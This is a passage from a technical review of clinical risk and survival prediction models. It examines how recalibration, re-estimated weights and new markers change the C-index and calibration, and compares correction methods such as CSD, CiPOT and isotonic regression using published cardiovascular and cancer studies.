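| Smoker, blood pressure 120 mmHg | 8.2% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 16.9% |
| Non-smoker, blood pressure 150 mmHg | 6.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 17.4% |

The smoker has the higher coronary risk and the non-smoker the higher stroke risk, both before and after recalibration. Recalibration reverses the order of their total risks because it increases stroke's share of the total, and blood pressure has more weight in the stroke model.

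The weights may also explain why the men's C-indices changed more than the women's. In the original model for men, the baseline coronary hazard is about three times the stroke hazard. In the Chinese cohort, 29,241 men had a stroke and 4,689 had a coronary event as the WHO model defines it. Recalibration therefore changed the men's ranking from one based mostly on the coronary weights to one based mostly on the stroke weights, which better matched the events that occurred.

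The coronary disease and stroke models for women start with equal baseline hazards and rank most women similarly. At age 60, being five years older multiplies both hazards by 1.69 for women, whereas for men it multiplies the coronary hazard by 1.44 and the stroke hazard by 1.63. Smoking has quite different weights in the two models for women, but only 2.3% of the women smoked daily.

Yang and colleagues give the same basic explanation. They note that recalibration left the discrimination of the coronary and stroke models unchanged in each region, so the combined model's discrimination could not change much.

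### Recalibrating men and women separately

Recalibration by sex works like recalibration by region. In the Kailuan cohort, the China-PAR model overestimated risk much more in women than in men. A rough correction multiplies each person's predicted risk by the ratio of observed to predicted risk for their sex. This would lower a woman's predicted risk from 10% to 5.2% and a man's from 8% to 6.6%, so the man would now rank higher.

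Li and colleagues do not report a C-index for both sexes combined, so the effect of these reversals on the ranking of the whole cohort is unknown.

SCORE2's recalibration varies by both sex and region. For the two 50-year-old smokers in the first section, the man's risk is 1.7 percentage points above the woman's in a low-risk country but only 0.3 points above in a very-high-risk one. With slightly higher blood pressure, the woman could rank above the man in the very-high-risk country but still below him in the low-risk one.

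### The "recalibrated SCORE" for Eastern Europe

In *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models*, Tillmann, Läll and colleagues (2020) updated the original SCORE model, which predicts cardiovascular death within ten years. They used data on 14,598 people from Russia, Poland and the Czech Republic, 338 of whom died of cardiovascular disease. They tested the result on 4,632 people in Estonia, 91 of whom died of cardiovascular disease. The C-index in Estonia was 0.832 for the original model and 0.851 for what the paper calls "recalibrated SCORE".

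The paper defines recalibration as adapting a model to differences in baseline risk, but the researchers fitted a new Cox model. Every weight could therefore change, which makes the update a revision. They also divided smoking into three categories instead of two, added the square of cholesterol, and included an indicator for whether a person's country had higher or lower baseline risk. These additions also make the update partly an extension.

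The published counts confirm that the order of predicted risks changed. A single strictly increasing function can move people across a threshold in only one direction. If it raises someone from below 5% to above 5%, everyone who was already above 5% must stay there. In Estonia, 215 people moved from below 5% to above it and 99 moved the other way. Each of the 215 started with a lower predicted risk than each of the 99 and ended with a higher one, which makes 21,285 reversed pairs.

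Some of these reversals affect the C-index. Eleven of the people who moved up and one of those who moved down died of cardiovascular disease. Among pairs of one person who died and one who did not, the reversals corrected the order of 11 × 98 = 1,078 pairs and made it wrong in 1 × 204 = 204. Together, these changes account for only about a tenth of the improvement in the C-index, so most of it came from changes in order among people who stayed on the same side of 5%.

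The country indicator cannot have contributed to the improvement in Estonia, because everyone there has the same value. It may have contributed in the original three countries, where the C-index rose more, from 0.783 to 0.818. Tillmann and colleagues suggest that the rise may also have been larger there because the original SCORE suited Estonia better or because the new model is overfitted. The size of the Estonian improvement is uncertain, because it is based on only 91 deaths and has no confidence interval.

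*Comparison of validation and application on various cardiovascular disease mortality risk prediction* uses the word "recalibration" just as loosely. It reports a "coefficients recalibration" in rural China that replaced the weights of five models with local ones. The models' C-indices improved, to between 0.776 and 0.795 in men and between 0.753 and 0.760 in women. Models with similar covariates tend to have similar C-indices once researchers refit their weights to the same people.

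Re-estimation is sometimes cited as recalibration. Wallisch, Heinze and colleagues (2020) updated three cardiovascular equations using data from 1.7 million Austrians. Li and colleagues cite the paper as an example of recalibration, although its title is *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations*. Readers therefore have to check whether a study kept the original weights and applied the same correction to everyone.

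### Crossing survival curves and median survival

In the earlier example of crossing survival curves, the ranking flipped because recalibration changed the predictions at one time but not at another. Some programs rank patients by predicted median survival, the time when predicted survival falls to 50%. When the curves cross, even multiplying every hazard by the same constant can change this ranking.

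In the next example, recalibration doubles everyone's cumulative hazard, which squares each survival probability. The medians assume straight lines between the times shown.

| Patient | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, original | 70% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 6.0 years |
| Q, original | 95% | 80% | 45% | 20% | 4.7 years |
| P, recalibrated | 49% | 36% | 30% | 20% | 1.0 years |
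| Q, recalibrated | 90% | 64% | 20% | 4% | 3.6 years |

Both before and after recalibration, P has the higher risk at one and three years, and Q has the higher risk at five and seven. A C-index based on risk at any one of these times would stay the same, and so would Antolini's version. But ranking by median survival makes Q the higher-risk patient before recalibration and P the higher-risk patient afterwards. This is because the new median is the time at which the old curve reached about 71%, and P's curve reached that level much earlier than Q's.

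In a Cox model, recalibration can vary over time without changing the ranking by median survival, as long as it is the same for everyone at each time, because the recalibrated curves still do not cross.

Medians cause another difficulty when events are rare. If recalibration halved the hazards in the example, P's survival at seven years would be 67% and the curve would not reach 50% during follow-up. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2021) describes two workarounds and criticises both. One drops survival to zero just after follow-up ends, which gives the same median to everyone whose curve has not yet reached 50%. The other extends the curve in a straight line. In the paper's example, survival was still 81% when follow-up ended at time 104, so the straight line would put the median at about 274.

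Some researchers prefer to rank patients by "expected mortality", the sum of a patient's cumulative hazards over a set of times. Multiplying every hazard by the same constant multiplies every sum by that constant, so the order stays the same. A factor that varies over time can change the order if patients' curves cross.

Sierra and colleagues found that expected mortality is numerically unstable when a model predicts survival close to zero, because the cumulative hazard then grows without limit. They recommend the restricted mean survival time, which is the average event-free time up to a chosen limit. But multiplying all hazards by a constant can change how patients rank on this measure too. In the example, P has a shorter restricted mean than Q over seven years (4.3 years against 4.6), but dividing both patients' hazards by ten would make Q's slightly shorter.

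Changing how patients are ranked can change a model's C-index without any recalibration. Sonabend and colleagues fitted a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, to data on rats. Its C-index was 0.757 by Antolini's version and 0.878 by Harrell's version with expected mortality used for the ranking. A Cox model scored 0.852 and 0.859, so it did better than the forest by Antolini's version and worse by Harrell's. If a study uses different ranking methods before and after an update, the change in C-index may come entirely from the change of method.

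The table below shows which updates can change the order of patients within a group, such as one region or sex, and which can change it between groups. In all but the last two rows, the C-index is assumed to use risk at a fixed time.

| Update | Order within a group | Order across groups |
|---|---|---|
| One strictly increasing function for everyone | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Isotonic regression for everyone | New ties only | New ties only |
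| A separate increasing function for each region or sex | Unchanged | Can change |
| Separate recalibration of two disease models before combining them | Can change | Can change |
| Refitting the weights (revision) | Can change | Can change |
| Adding a covariate that varies within groups (extension) | Can change | Can change |
| One function for everyone at each time, ranking by median survival, curves do not cross | Unchanged | Unchanged |
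| One function for everyone at each time, ranking by median survival, curves cross | Can change | Can change |

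## Experiments on machine-learning survival models

Neural networks can predict survival from complex inputs, such as microscope images of a tumour or the activity of thousands of genes. Researchers mostly compare these models by their C-index. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) tested whether these models' survival probabilities are also accurate, and whether a simple correction after training can fix them.

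### Cancer models that combine images and gene data

Ghawami trained three such models, SurvPath, MCAT and MMP, on 1,004 breast cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. Only 149 of the patients had died, and the other 85% were censored. Each model made predictions for each of five groups of patients, or folds, after training on the other four. A test then compared predicted with observed survival in each fold at about 42 months, the median time to death among patients who died. After correction for multiple testing, 12 of the 15 tests rejected the hypothesis that the model was calibrated. SurvPath and MCAT overestimated risk among patients with a predicted survival of 40% to 70%.

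SurvPath predicts a survival curve directly, by estimating the hazard in each of four time intervals. It is unclear whether the other two models also predict their curves directly. Ghawami's methods section describes those curves as reconstructed from a single risk score per patient, but the discussion treats them as the models' own output. SurvPath's failure in four of five folds after the correction is the strongest evidence that a model's own curves were wrong.

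A second experiment covered 11 model designs and five types of cancer. It used risk scores that other researchers had already computed, so all the survival curves had to be reconstructed. Ghawami raised the Kaplan–Meier curve of the training patients to a power that depends on the patient's score $r$:

$$\hat S(t \mid x) = \hat S_{\text{KM}}(t)^{\exp(r - r_{\text{median}})}$$

Of these 275 tests, 154 rejected calibration, bringing the total for both experiments to 166 of 290. The formula treats the score as the prognostic index of a Cox model, but a network trained in another way may produce scores on a different scale. If those scores are too spread out for the formula, the reconstructed risks will be too extreme, regardless of what the network itself would have predicted. Ghawami checked the reconstruction on a Cox model and found no distortion, but acknowledges that this check cannot validate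 the method for networks without proportional hazards.

The same doubt applies to the most striking pattern in the second experiment. Networks that combine image and gene data by "gating", which scales features by learned factors, failed 19 of 75 tests. Networks that multiply the two sets of features together failed 54 of 75, and those that place them side by side failed 60 of 75. Ghawami suggests that the last two designs leave more room for overfitting, but they might instead produce more widely spread scores, which the reconstruction would turn into extreme probabilities.

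The test is also prone to false alarms when each fold has few deaths. Ghawami estimates that it rejects 17% to 21% of well-calibrated models at these sample sizes, instead of the intended 5%. At a rate of 20%, about 58 of the 290 tests would reject by mistake, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain 166 rejections, but they make any single rejection weak evidence of poor calibration.

A high C-index did not ensure good calibration. MCAT had the highest C-index in the audit, 0.817 on brain tumours, but failed the calibration test in all five folds. Every model with a C-index above 0.65 failed in at least two folds, and Ghawami concludes that there is a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. The trade-off is not strict, however, because Platt scaling can improve calibration without reducing discrimination.

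### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

For each fold, Ghawami fitted a logistic (Platt) correction to the predictions for the other four folds and applied it to the fold left out. The C-index did not change. It was calculated within each fold, so using a different correction for each fold could not affect it.

| Model | C-index | Failed folds, before / after | Integrated Brier score, before | After |
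|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 0.669 ± 0.063 | 5 / 1 | 0.223 ± 0.117 | 0.216 |
| MCAT | 0.645 ± 0.057 | 5 / 2 | 0.311 ± 0.229 | 0.219 |
| MMP | 0.598 ± 0.081 | 4 / 3 | 0.120 ± 0.032 | 0.127 |

The margins are standard deviations across folds. The failure counts omit the correction for multiple tests, so the total before scaling is 14 instead of 12. MMP's Brier scores leave out one fold, in which 8 of 30 deaths came after the predicted curves ended.

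MCAT improved the most because it had the worst average Brier score before recalibration, 0.311. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every patient at all times would give a better score, about 0.25. The standard deviation of 0.229 suggests that one or two very poor folds account for much of MCAT's high average.

MMP's integrated Brier score rose slightly even though one more fold passed the test. This may be because Ghawami fitted the correction at 42 months and applied it to the whole curve. The score also covers other times, where the correction may make the predictions less accurate.

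Isotonic regression did not help, as four of five folds still failed for every model. Ghawami attributes this to overfitting, since there were only about 360 training points. The four training folds together contain about 800 patients, so the rest had presumably been censored before 42 months. If the fit left them out, both corrections would tend to overestimate risk, as in the German breast cancer example in the first section.

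### Correcting the whole survival curve

Some methods correct all times together, aiming for distribution calibration, or D-calibration, which is based on each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of their event. If the predicted survival curves are right, 10% of patients have the event while their curve is above 90%, another 10% while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on down to zero.

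D-calibration is a property of the whole group. A model that gives every patient the same Kaplan–Meier curve satisfies it, even though such a model cannot rank patients by risk. SurvPath's predictions still passed a test of D-calibration (p = 0.80) after Ghawami shuffled them among patients. Ghawami attributes this to the coarseness of the curves, which have only four time intervals.

#### Conformalized survival distributions: moving the times

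*Conformalized Survival Distributions* presents CSD, a method that moves survival curves along the time axis. It needs a set of calibration patients, ideally separate from those used for training. For each calibration patient, it finds the times at which the predicted curve falls to 90%, 80% and so on.

At the 50% level, the predicted time is the median survival time. Suppose the model predicts medians of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years for five patients, who have the event at 5, 4, 5.5, 5 and 11 years. Four of the five have the event after their predicted median, when only about half should. The errors, predicted minus actual, are −3, −1, −1.5, +1 and −3 years, and the middle one is −1.5. CSD subtracts this from every predicted median, which adds 1.5 years to each. Two patients now have the event before their new median, two after it and one exactly at it.

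At another survival level $\rho$, the method uses the corresponding quantile $Q_\rho$ of the errors at that level:

$$\hat q_{\text{new}}(\rho \mid x) = \hat q(\rho \mid x) - Q_\rho$$

Here $\hat q(\rho \mid x)$ is the time at which the predicted survival of a patient with covariates $x$ falls to $\rho$. For each censored patient, CSD draws 1,000 possible event times from the Kaplan–Meier curve, restricted to times after censoring. It counts each uncensored patient 1,000 times so that all patients have equal weight.

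Because the shift differs between risk levels, the new curve can be impossible, with a patient reaching a higher cumulative risk before a lower one. For example, if a patient's risk originally reaches 50% at year 5 and 60% at year 6, and these times move earlier by two and four years, the risk now reaches 60% at year 2 and 50% at year 3. The times then have to be put back in order.

The method's developers tested it on 11 datasets with seven types of model, which gave 76 usable combinations, each evaluated on ten random splits. The D-calibration error fell in 68 combinations (35 significantly) and rose in eight (one significantly). The integrated Brier score improved in 61 (14 significantly) and worsened in 12 (none significantly). The C-index was unchanged in 60, and none of the differences in the other 16 was significant.

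Adding a calibration penalty during training was riskier. On two of the datasets, a penalty called X-cal improved calibration only as the C-index fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

#### CiPOT: rescaling the probabilities

Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, followed CSD with CiPOT, which moves the curves up or down instead:

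1. For each calibration patient, record the predicted survival at the time of that patient's event.
2. Sort these values. With perfect D-calibration, a third of them would be below 33% and two thirds below 67%.
3. Relabel the heights so that this becomes true. If a third of the values are below 28% and two thirds below 47%, a predicted survival of 28% becomes 33% and one of 47% becomes 67%.

Written as a formula, with $\hat F(s)$ as the share of calibration patients whose recorded value is at most $s$, the new curve is

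$$\hat S_{\text{new}}(t \mid x) = \hat F\left(\hat S(t \mid x)\right)$$

CiPOT applies the same increasing function to every patient at every time. A patient censored when their predicted survival probability was 60% could have the event when that probability is anywhere between 60% and zero, and the method spreads the patient evenly over this range.

Qi and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected models in 104 combinations of dataset and model. D-calibration improved in 95 (50 significantly) and worsened in nine (one significantly). The integrated Brier score improved in 63 (14 significantly) and worsened in 23 (none significantly). CiPOT had better D-calibration than CSD in 68 combinations and worse in 36.

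CSD tended to do better when the original model was badly wrong. The DeepHit network's predicted survival falls to zero by the end of the study period, but in one dataset 68% of people were still event-free at that point. Rescaling cannot change a prediction of zero, whereas CSD can move the end of the curve to a later time.

Qi and colleagues also wanted predictions to be calibrated within subgroups. They searched a quarter of the test patients for the worst-calibrated subgroup and measured that subgroup's error in the remaining patients. CiPOT reduced the error in 64 of 69 comparisons, significantly in 29. Their proof of calibration for individual patients assumes that the original model's predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, which limits its usefulness.

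### Whether CiPOT preserves the C-index

Qi and colleagues write that CiPOT improves calibration "without compromising discrimination". Jain and colleagues list it as a method that does not in general preserve the C-index. The two statements concern different ways of ranking patients.

CiPOT keeps patients in the same order of predicted survival at each time, so it doesn't change the AUC at any time or Antolini's C-index. In practice, it calculates the new curves at typically 9 to 49 survival probabilities, and using very few can miss a crossing between two curves.

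Harrell's C-index can change if the program ranks patients by median survival and their survival curves cross, as with patients P and Q in the previous section. CiPOT rescales survival probabilities in the same way that squaring them did in that example.

CSD, by contrast, moves everyone's median by the same amount, so Harrell's C-index based on medians stays the same, but the order of patients' predicted risks at a fixed time can change. Suppose patients A and B both have a predicted median of 100 days, and A's survival curve is below B's before that day and above it afterwards. If CSD moves both medians to day 150, the curves cross there instead, and A changes from the lower-risk to the higher-risk patient between days 100 and 150.

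In the tests of CiPOT, Harrell's C-index was the same to three digits in 75 of 104 combinations, higher in seven and lower in 22. None of the differences was significant, although the larger number of decreases may reflect small losses for some models.

The dispute does not arise for Cox models, including those in which a neural network calculates the prognostic index. Their predicted survival curves do not cross, so CiPOT also keeps the order of the median survival times. Jain and colleagues' experiments use only Cox models.

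### Isotonic survival regression

Jain and colleagues' method replaces the curves of a Cox-type model with a surface that obeys the rule described earlier: predicted survival never rises with time or with the risk score. The difficulty is censoring, which the method handles in three steps:

1. Fit one model for the event and another for censoring on the training patients.
2. For each calibration patient and each time, combine the event model's prediction with what happened to the patient. The result is a provisional survival value, or pseudo-outcome.
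3. Smooth these values with isotonic regression, alternating between the two directions, risk and time, until the surface obeys the rule in both.

With time divided into short intervals, the pseudo-outcome for patient $i$ is

$$\tilde S_i(t) = \hat S_i(t) - \sum_{u \le t} \frac{\hat S_i(t)}{\hat S_i(u)\,\hat G_i(u)}\left(e_i(u) - a_i(u)\,\hat h_i(u)\right)$$

Here $e_i(u)$ is 1 if patient $i$ has the event in interval $u$, $a_i(u)$ is 1 if the patient is under observation during that interval, $\hat h_i(u)$ is the predicted chance of the event in that interval, and $\hat G_i(u)$ is the predicted chance of still being uncensored.

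Suppose the model gives a patient a 90% chance of surviving each half-year, and so an 81% chance of surviving the year. If the patient dies in the first half-year, the pseudo-outcome at one year is 0. If the patient is censored at six months, it is 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90, the model's estimate for the remaining half-year. Patients who remain under observation must also represent those who were censored. If a fifth of similar patients are censored at six months, the pseudo-outcome is 0.90 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.025 for a patient who survives the whole year and 0.90 − 0.9/0.8 = −0.225 for one who dies in the second half. As with the pseudo-values used for calibration curves, smoothing these values over many patients gives usable estimates.

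The pseudo-outcomes are right on average if either the event model or the censoring model is correct, a property known as double robustness. A simpler version uses only uncensored patients and weights them, so it depends entirely on the censoring model.

Jain and colleagues used data from about 10,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, with 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The event was death or worsening of the cancer. One network used written pathology reports and had a C-index of 0.643, and the other used gene activity and had a C-index of 0.686 (both ± 0.002). The next table gives averages over 100 runs, plus or minus two standard errors. The D-calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the distribution of the patients' values and an even spread.

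| Correction | D-calibration error, reports | D-calibration error, genes | Integrated Brier score, reports | Integrated Brier score, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 ± 0.33 | 3.71 ± 0.20 | 0.184 ± 0.007 | 0.154 ± 0.005 |
| CSD | 7.20 ± 0.56 | 4.78 ± 0.38 | 0.185 ± 0.007 | 0.155 ± 0.006 |
| CiPOT | 6.27 ± 0.34 | 3.58 ± 0.20 | 0.184 ± 0.007 | 0.154 ± 0.005 |
| Isotonic, weighted | 7.61 ± 0.54 | 6.98 ± 0.55 | 0.189 ± 0.008 | 0.156 ± 0.007 |
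| Isotonic, doubly robust | 5.38 ± 0.35 | 3.45 ± 0.24 | 0.182 ± 0.007 | 0.152 ± 0.006 |

The doubly robust version clearly reduced the D-calibration error for the pathology reports. For gene activity, its interval overlaps the uncorrected model's. Its Brier scores are only 0.002 lower, well within the margins. The differences between methods are small, though they may be more certain than these margins indicate if all methods used the same splits in each run.

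Jain and colleagues think their method did better because it allows censoring to depend on covariates. The results fit this explanation, since the censoring model discriminated better with the pathology reports (C-index 0.672) than with gene activity (0.565), and the method's gain was larger with the reports. The comparison may also favour their method, because the evaluation used censoring weights from the same kind of model.

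### Competing risks

A patient with breast cancer may die of the cancer, heart disease or something else, and a competing-risks model predicts the probability of each. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on 10,000 patients from SEER, an American cancer registry. They compared each model's average predictions with the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which extends the Kaplan–Meier estimate to competing events. Over five runs, the neural networks DeepHit and SurvTRACE had errors of 0.18 ± 0.13 and 0.24 ± 0.17, and both failed the calibration test every time. A Fine–Gray model had an error of 0.00 and passed every time.

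Alberge and colleagues' first correction shifts every prediction by the same amount. If the average predicted risk of dying from cancer within five years is 12% and the Aalen–Johansen estimate is 9%, everyone's risk falls by three percentage points. They prove that this leaves the C-index for competing risks unchanged, since it compares patients at a fixed time and the shift preserves their order. However, the shift can produce negative risks, and here it would turn a 2% risk into −1%.

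The second correction, temperature scaling, raises each patient's probabilities to a power $\beta$ at each time and rescales them to add up to 100%:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

Alberge and colleagues report that temperature scaling also leaves discrimination unchanged, but their proof covers only the shift. With three or more outcomes, temperature scaling can reorder patients, because a patient's new cancer risk also depends on the probabilities of the other outcomes. Suppose patient A has a 40% risk of dying from cancer, a 30% risk of dying from another cause and a 30% chance of survival, while patient B's probabilities are 42%, 57% and 1%. With $\beta = 2$, A's cancer risk rises to 47% and B's falls to 35%, which reverses their order.

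Rescaling risks can change the order of patients even without raising them to a power. Alberge and colleagues found that discrimination changed when a model's probabilities did not add up to 100% and had to be normalised. For example, if a patient's probabilities are 22%, 48% and 50%, they add up to 120%, so normalising lowers the first risk to 18.3%. The patient then ranks below another whose risk was 20% and whose probabilities already added up to 100%.

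Both corrections reduced the integrated Brier score of the poorly calibrated models. The shift gave the best calibration throughout and lower Brier scores on smaller datasets, while temperature scaling seemed to work better on larger ones. The Brier score is stronger evidence than the calibration measure, which compares only the average prediction with the Aalen–Johansen estimate. The shift forces these two to match, so it is almost guaranteed to do well on that measure.

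### How researchers evaluate their models

Lillelund and colleagues' review of 92 papers suggests that many studies would miss such problems. By the review's criteria, about 72% of the papers did not fully match their evaluation to their aims (73% of those that proposed methods and 68% of those that applied them). One paper presented a network for predicting when patients with leukaemia would have an event, but evaluated it only with Harrell's C-index.

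Lillelund and colleagues also asked whether authors had stated, justified or corrected for their assumptions about censoring, so the 72% is not the share of papers that ignored calibration. One of their examples of a mismatch is MOTOR, a model trained on 55 million patient records, because its developers aimed to predict event times but never measured the error in those times. The developers did report the Brier score and a calibration test. Da Silva and Alvares therefore overstate the finding when they say an overwhelming majority of papers report the C-index alone.

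da Silva and Alvares tested the argument on three published models from outside medicine, with mixed results. A model of hard-drive failure with a published C-index of 0.958 underestimated the risk of failure by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months. But their direct test of whether other measures would reverse the ranking of models found no significant evidence that they would.

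One defence of current practice that Lillelund and colleagues discuss is that the C-index suits general comparisons of methods, because it does not depend on the baseline hazard or on how common the event is, and because models that improve on it often improve on other measures too. They reply that good ranking does not guarantee good probabilities, and that some networks trained mainly to rank patients do poorly on other measures. The defence is stronger if recalibration follows. The CSD paper recommends finding the model that ranks best, then correcting its probabilities. But if a paper reports only the C-index, readers cannot tell how much correction the model needs or whether correction would work.

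Lillelund and colleagues argue that a measure's bias can differ between models that make different assumptions about censoring. This answers the other defence of biased measures, which is that comparisons remain fair because all models evaluated on the same data share the bias. If the sickest patients drop out, a model recalibrated to match the Kaplan–Meier estimate will underestimate risk, and an evaluation that relies on the same estimate would count this error as an improvement.

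## When better ranking needs new weights or new covariates

Researchers can improve a model's ranking by giving its existing covariates new weights, fitting curves in place of straight lines, or adding interactions, which let one covariate change the effect of another. They can also add a covariate that carries new information. At some point only new information helps, because a given set of covariates limits how well any score based on them can rank patients.

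### The best ranking that given covariates allow

Take the true risk to be the event frequency among all patients with the same covariate values. Suppose two patients have true ten-year risks of 40% and 10%. The chance that only the higher-risk patient has the event is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, and the chance that only the other does is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. Ranking the 40% patient higher is therefore right in six out of seven such pairs. For any two true risks $q_1 > q_2$,

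$$q_1(1-q_2) - q_2(1-q_1) = q_1 - q_2 > 0$$

so the order of the true risks is the best bet for every pair. A score built from the same covariates cannot separate patients whose covariates are identical, so on average no such score ranks patients better at that time. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives the general result.

The same work relates the lowest possible share of ranking errors to the average difference between two patients' true risks. Written as a limit on fixed-time concordance (the AUC), with $q$ and $q'$ as the true risks of two randomly chosen patients and $\bar q$ as the average risk, this becomes

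$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|q - q'|}{4\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}$$

In the example with 300 patients and observed risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, the average difference in risk between two patients is 0.133 and the limit on concordance is 0.686. The model already had that concordance, so if its covariates identify only a patient's group, no new weights can raise it.

Blanche and colleagues prove a stronger version for survival data. For any cut-off on a score, the detection rate is the share of patients with the event who score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event who score above it. Among all scores computed from the same covariates, the true risk by time $t$ has the highest detection rate at every false-positive rate.

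The earlier counterexample showed that Harrell's C-index can be higher for another score than for the true risk. *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* proves that concordance is highest when the score ranks patients by their true hazard at each event time.

In a simulation from that paper, one group had a constant hazard of 0.5, while the other's hazard started at zero, rose steadily and passed 0.5 partway through. By time 1.05, the second group had a slightly higher true risk (42% against 41%), but the first group had more of the early events. Ranking patients by their true risk at 1.05 therefore gave a C-index of 0.48, while a wrong model that halved the second group's hazard scored 0.52. When patients were ranked by their hazard at the time of each event, the true model had the highest score in 98 of 100 simulated datasets. But it always tied with a model that made the second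 group's later hazard ten times too high, because that error did not change the order. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) extends the warning about the C-index to models with competing events.

### New weights for the same covariates

A model can fall short of the limit because it gives its covariates the wrong weights or assumes the wrong shape for their effects. Suppose equal numbers of patients are underweight, of normal weight and overweight, with risks of 20%, 10% and 20%. If body weight enters the model as a straight line, concordance is 0.5 whichever way the line slopes. A curve that assigns higher risk to both underweight and overweight patients raises concordance to 0.58 without any new measurement.

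In an Austrian study, Wallisch and colleagues measured how much new weights can add in practice. They used health-screening records from 1,684,012 people aged 30 to 79. They re-estimated the weights of three American equations on two thirds of these people and tested the results on the rest. The outcome was a cardiovascular event within five years.

| Equation | Women, original weights | Women, new weights | Men, original weights | Men, new weights |
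|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham 1991 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.755 | 0.770 |
| Framingham 2008 | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.773 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

The C-indices rose by 0.005 to 0.020. Correcting only the baseline would have left them at their original values.

The gains are small because the original weights were already roughly right. The earlier formula relates the C-index to the spread of the prognostic index. Under that formula, a score whose correlation with the best index is $\rho$ has the same C-index as one with $\rho$ times the spread. A correlation of about 0.92 between the old and new scores would account for the largest gain in the table.

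The weight on age increased a lot in the two Framingham equations, while the effects of all covariates weakened in the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE). If the PCE effects had all shrunk by the same proportion, the change would have been equivalent to a slope correction and would not have altered the ranking. Only differences in shrinkage between covariates could reorder people, which may be why new weights helped the PCE least.

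New weights also changed many people's risk category, mostly because they shifted the overall level of predicted risk. With the PCE, 64.1% of people moved to a higher category and 0.4% to a lower one, because the original equations had underestimated risk at all ages. Recalibration would also have moved many of these people.

The Framingham 2008 equation gives better evidence of improved ranking. The original equation put 101,442 people in the category from 1.25% to 2.49%. The new weights moved 60,326 of them down, and this group had an observed risk of 1.04%. Observed risk was 1.66% among the 36,074 who stayed and 2.97% among the 4,059 who moved up one category. Another 221 people moved up three categories, and 12% of them had an event. The new weights raised the estimates for a few people whose risk the original equation had badly underestimated, but groups this small have little effect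 on a C-index calculated from all pairs.

Re-estimating a model's weights can also correct errors that recalibration leaves in place. The original Framingham equations were accurate for people up to 65 but underestimated the risk of older women. Giving more weight to age can raise an older woman's predicted risk above that of a younger smoker with the same original score.

Wallisch and colleagues suggest nonlinear effects, more complex interactions and machine learning as ways to improve prediction from the same covariates. They also found that the covariates in the Framingham equations explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that age accounted for most of that 7%.

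### A marker that divides the high-risk group

Suppose a blood test divides the 100 high-risk patients in the 300-patient example into two groups of 50. In one group, 10 patients have the event (20%), and in the other, 30 do (60%). The original prediction of 40% was correct for all 100 patients together, but recalibrating it could not have separated the two groups.

| | Without the marker | With the marker |
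|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered pairs | 8,600 | 9,000 |
| Tied pairs | 4,900 | 5,100 |
| Wrongly ordered pairs | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Ten-year concordance | 0.686 | 0.717 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0156 | 0.0289 |
| Brier score | 0.1633 | 0.1500 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement in the Brier score comes from resolution. The improvement in concordance comes entirely from pairs within the old high-risk group. All 2,400 of those pairs used to be tied. With the marker, 1,200 are in the right order, 200 are in the wrong order and 1,000 are still tied. Pairs of one high-risk and one middle-risk patient have no net effect, because half of the high-risk patients now tie with the middle group, and the credit lost on pairs that used to be in the right order equals the credit gained on pairs that used to be in the wrong order.

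### Progesterone receptors and breast cancer

McLernon and colleagues added the tumour's progesterone receptor level to the Rotterdam breast cancer model. With the other covariates equal, a woman with a low level (4 fmol/mg) had 1.46 times the event rate of a woman with a high level (198 fmol/mg). The woman with the 30 mm grade 3 tumour in the first section had a five-year risk of 35.7%. The extended model puts her risk at about 40% if her receptor level is low and 29% if it is high.

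| | Rotterdam, without | Rotterdam, with | Germany, without | Germany, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C-index | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.652 | 0.675 |
| Uno's C-index | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| AUC at five years | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.678 | 0.704 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| Index of prediction accuracy | 15.5% | 16.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

The Brier score in the German data fell by 0.008, several times more than recalibration could have achieved, since the original model was already well calibrated there. Calibration hardly changed. The ratio of observed to predicted risk went from 1.02 to 0.99 and the calibration slope from 1.06 to 1.14, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

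A marker rarely helps more in new patients than in the data used to estimate its weight. One possible reason it did here is that all the German patients had affected lymph nodes, whereas many of the Rotterdam women had none. The node count therefore separated the German patients less well, so the marker could improve the ranking more. Chance is another possible reason, because the German cohort had only 285 events within five years. The better ranking did not lead to better decisions about chemotherapy at the 23% risk threshold that McLernon and colleagues examined.

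### Two blood markers in Kailuan

In the Kailuan cohort, Li and colleagues added two markers to each of their three cardiovascular equations: C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, and the triglyceride-glucose index, a sign of insulin resistance calculated from fasting blood fat and blood sugar. In both sexes, both markers were associated with heart attacks and strokes after adjustment for the original risk score, but adding them did not significantly raise the C-index of any equation.

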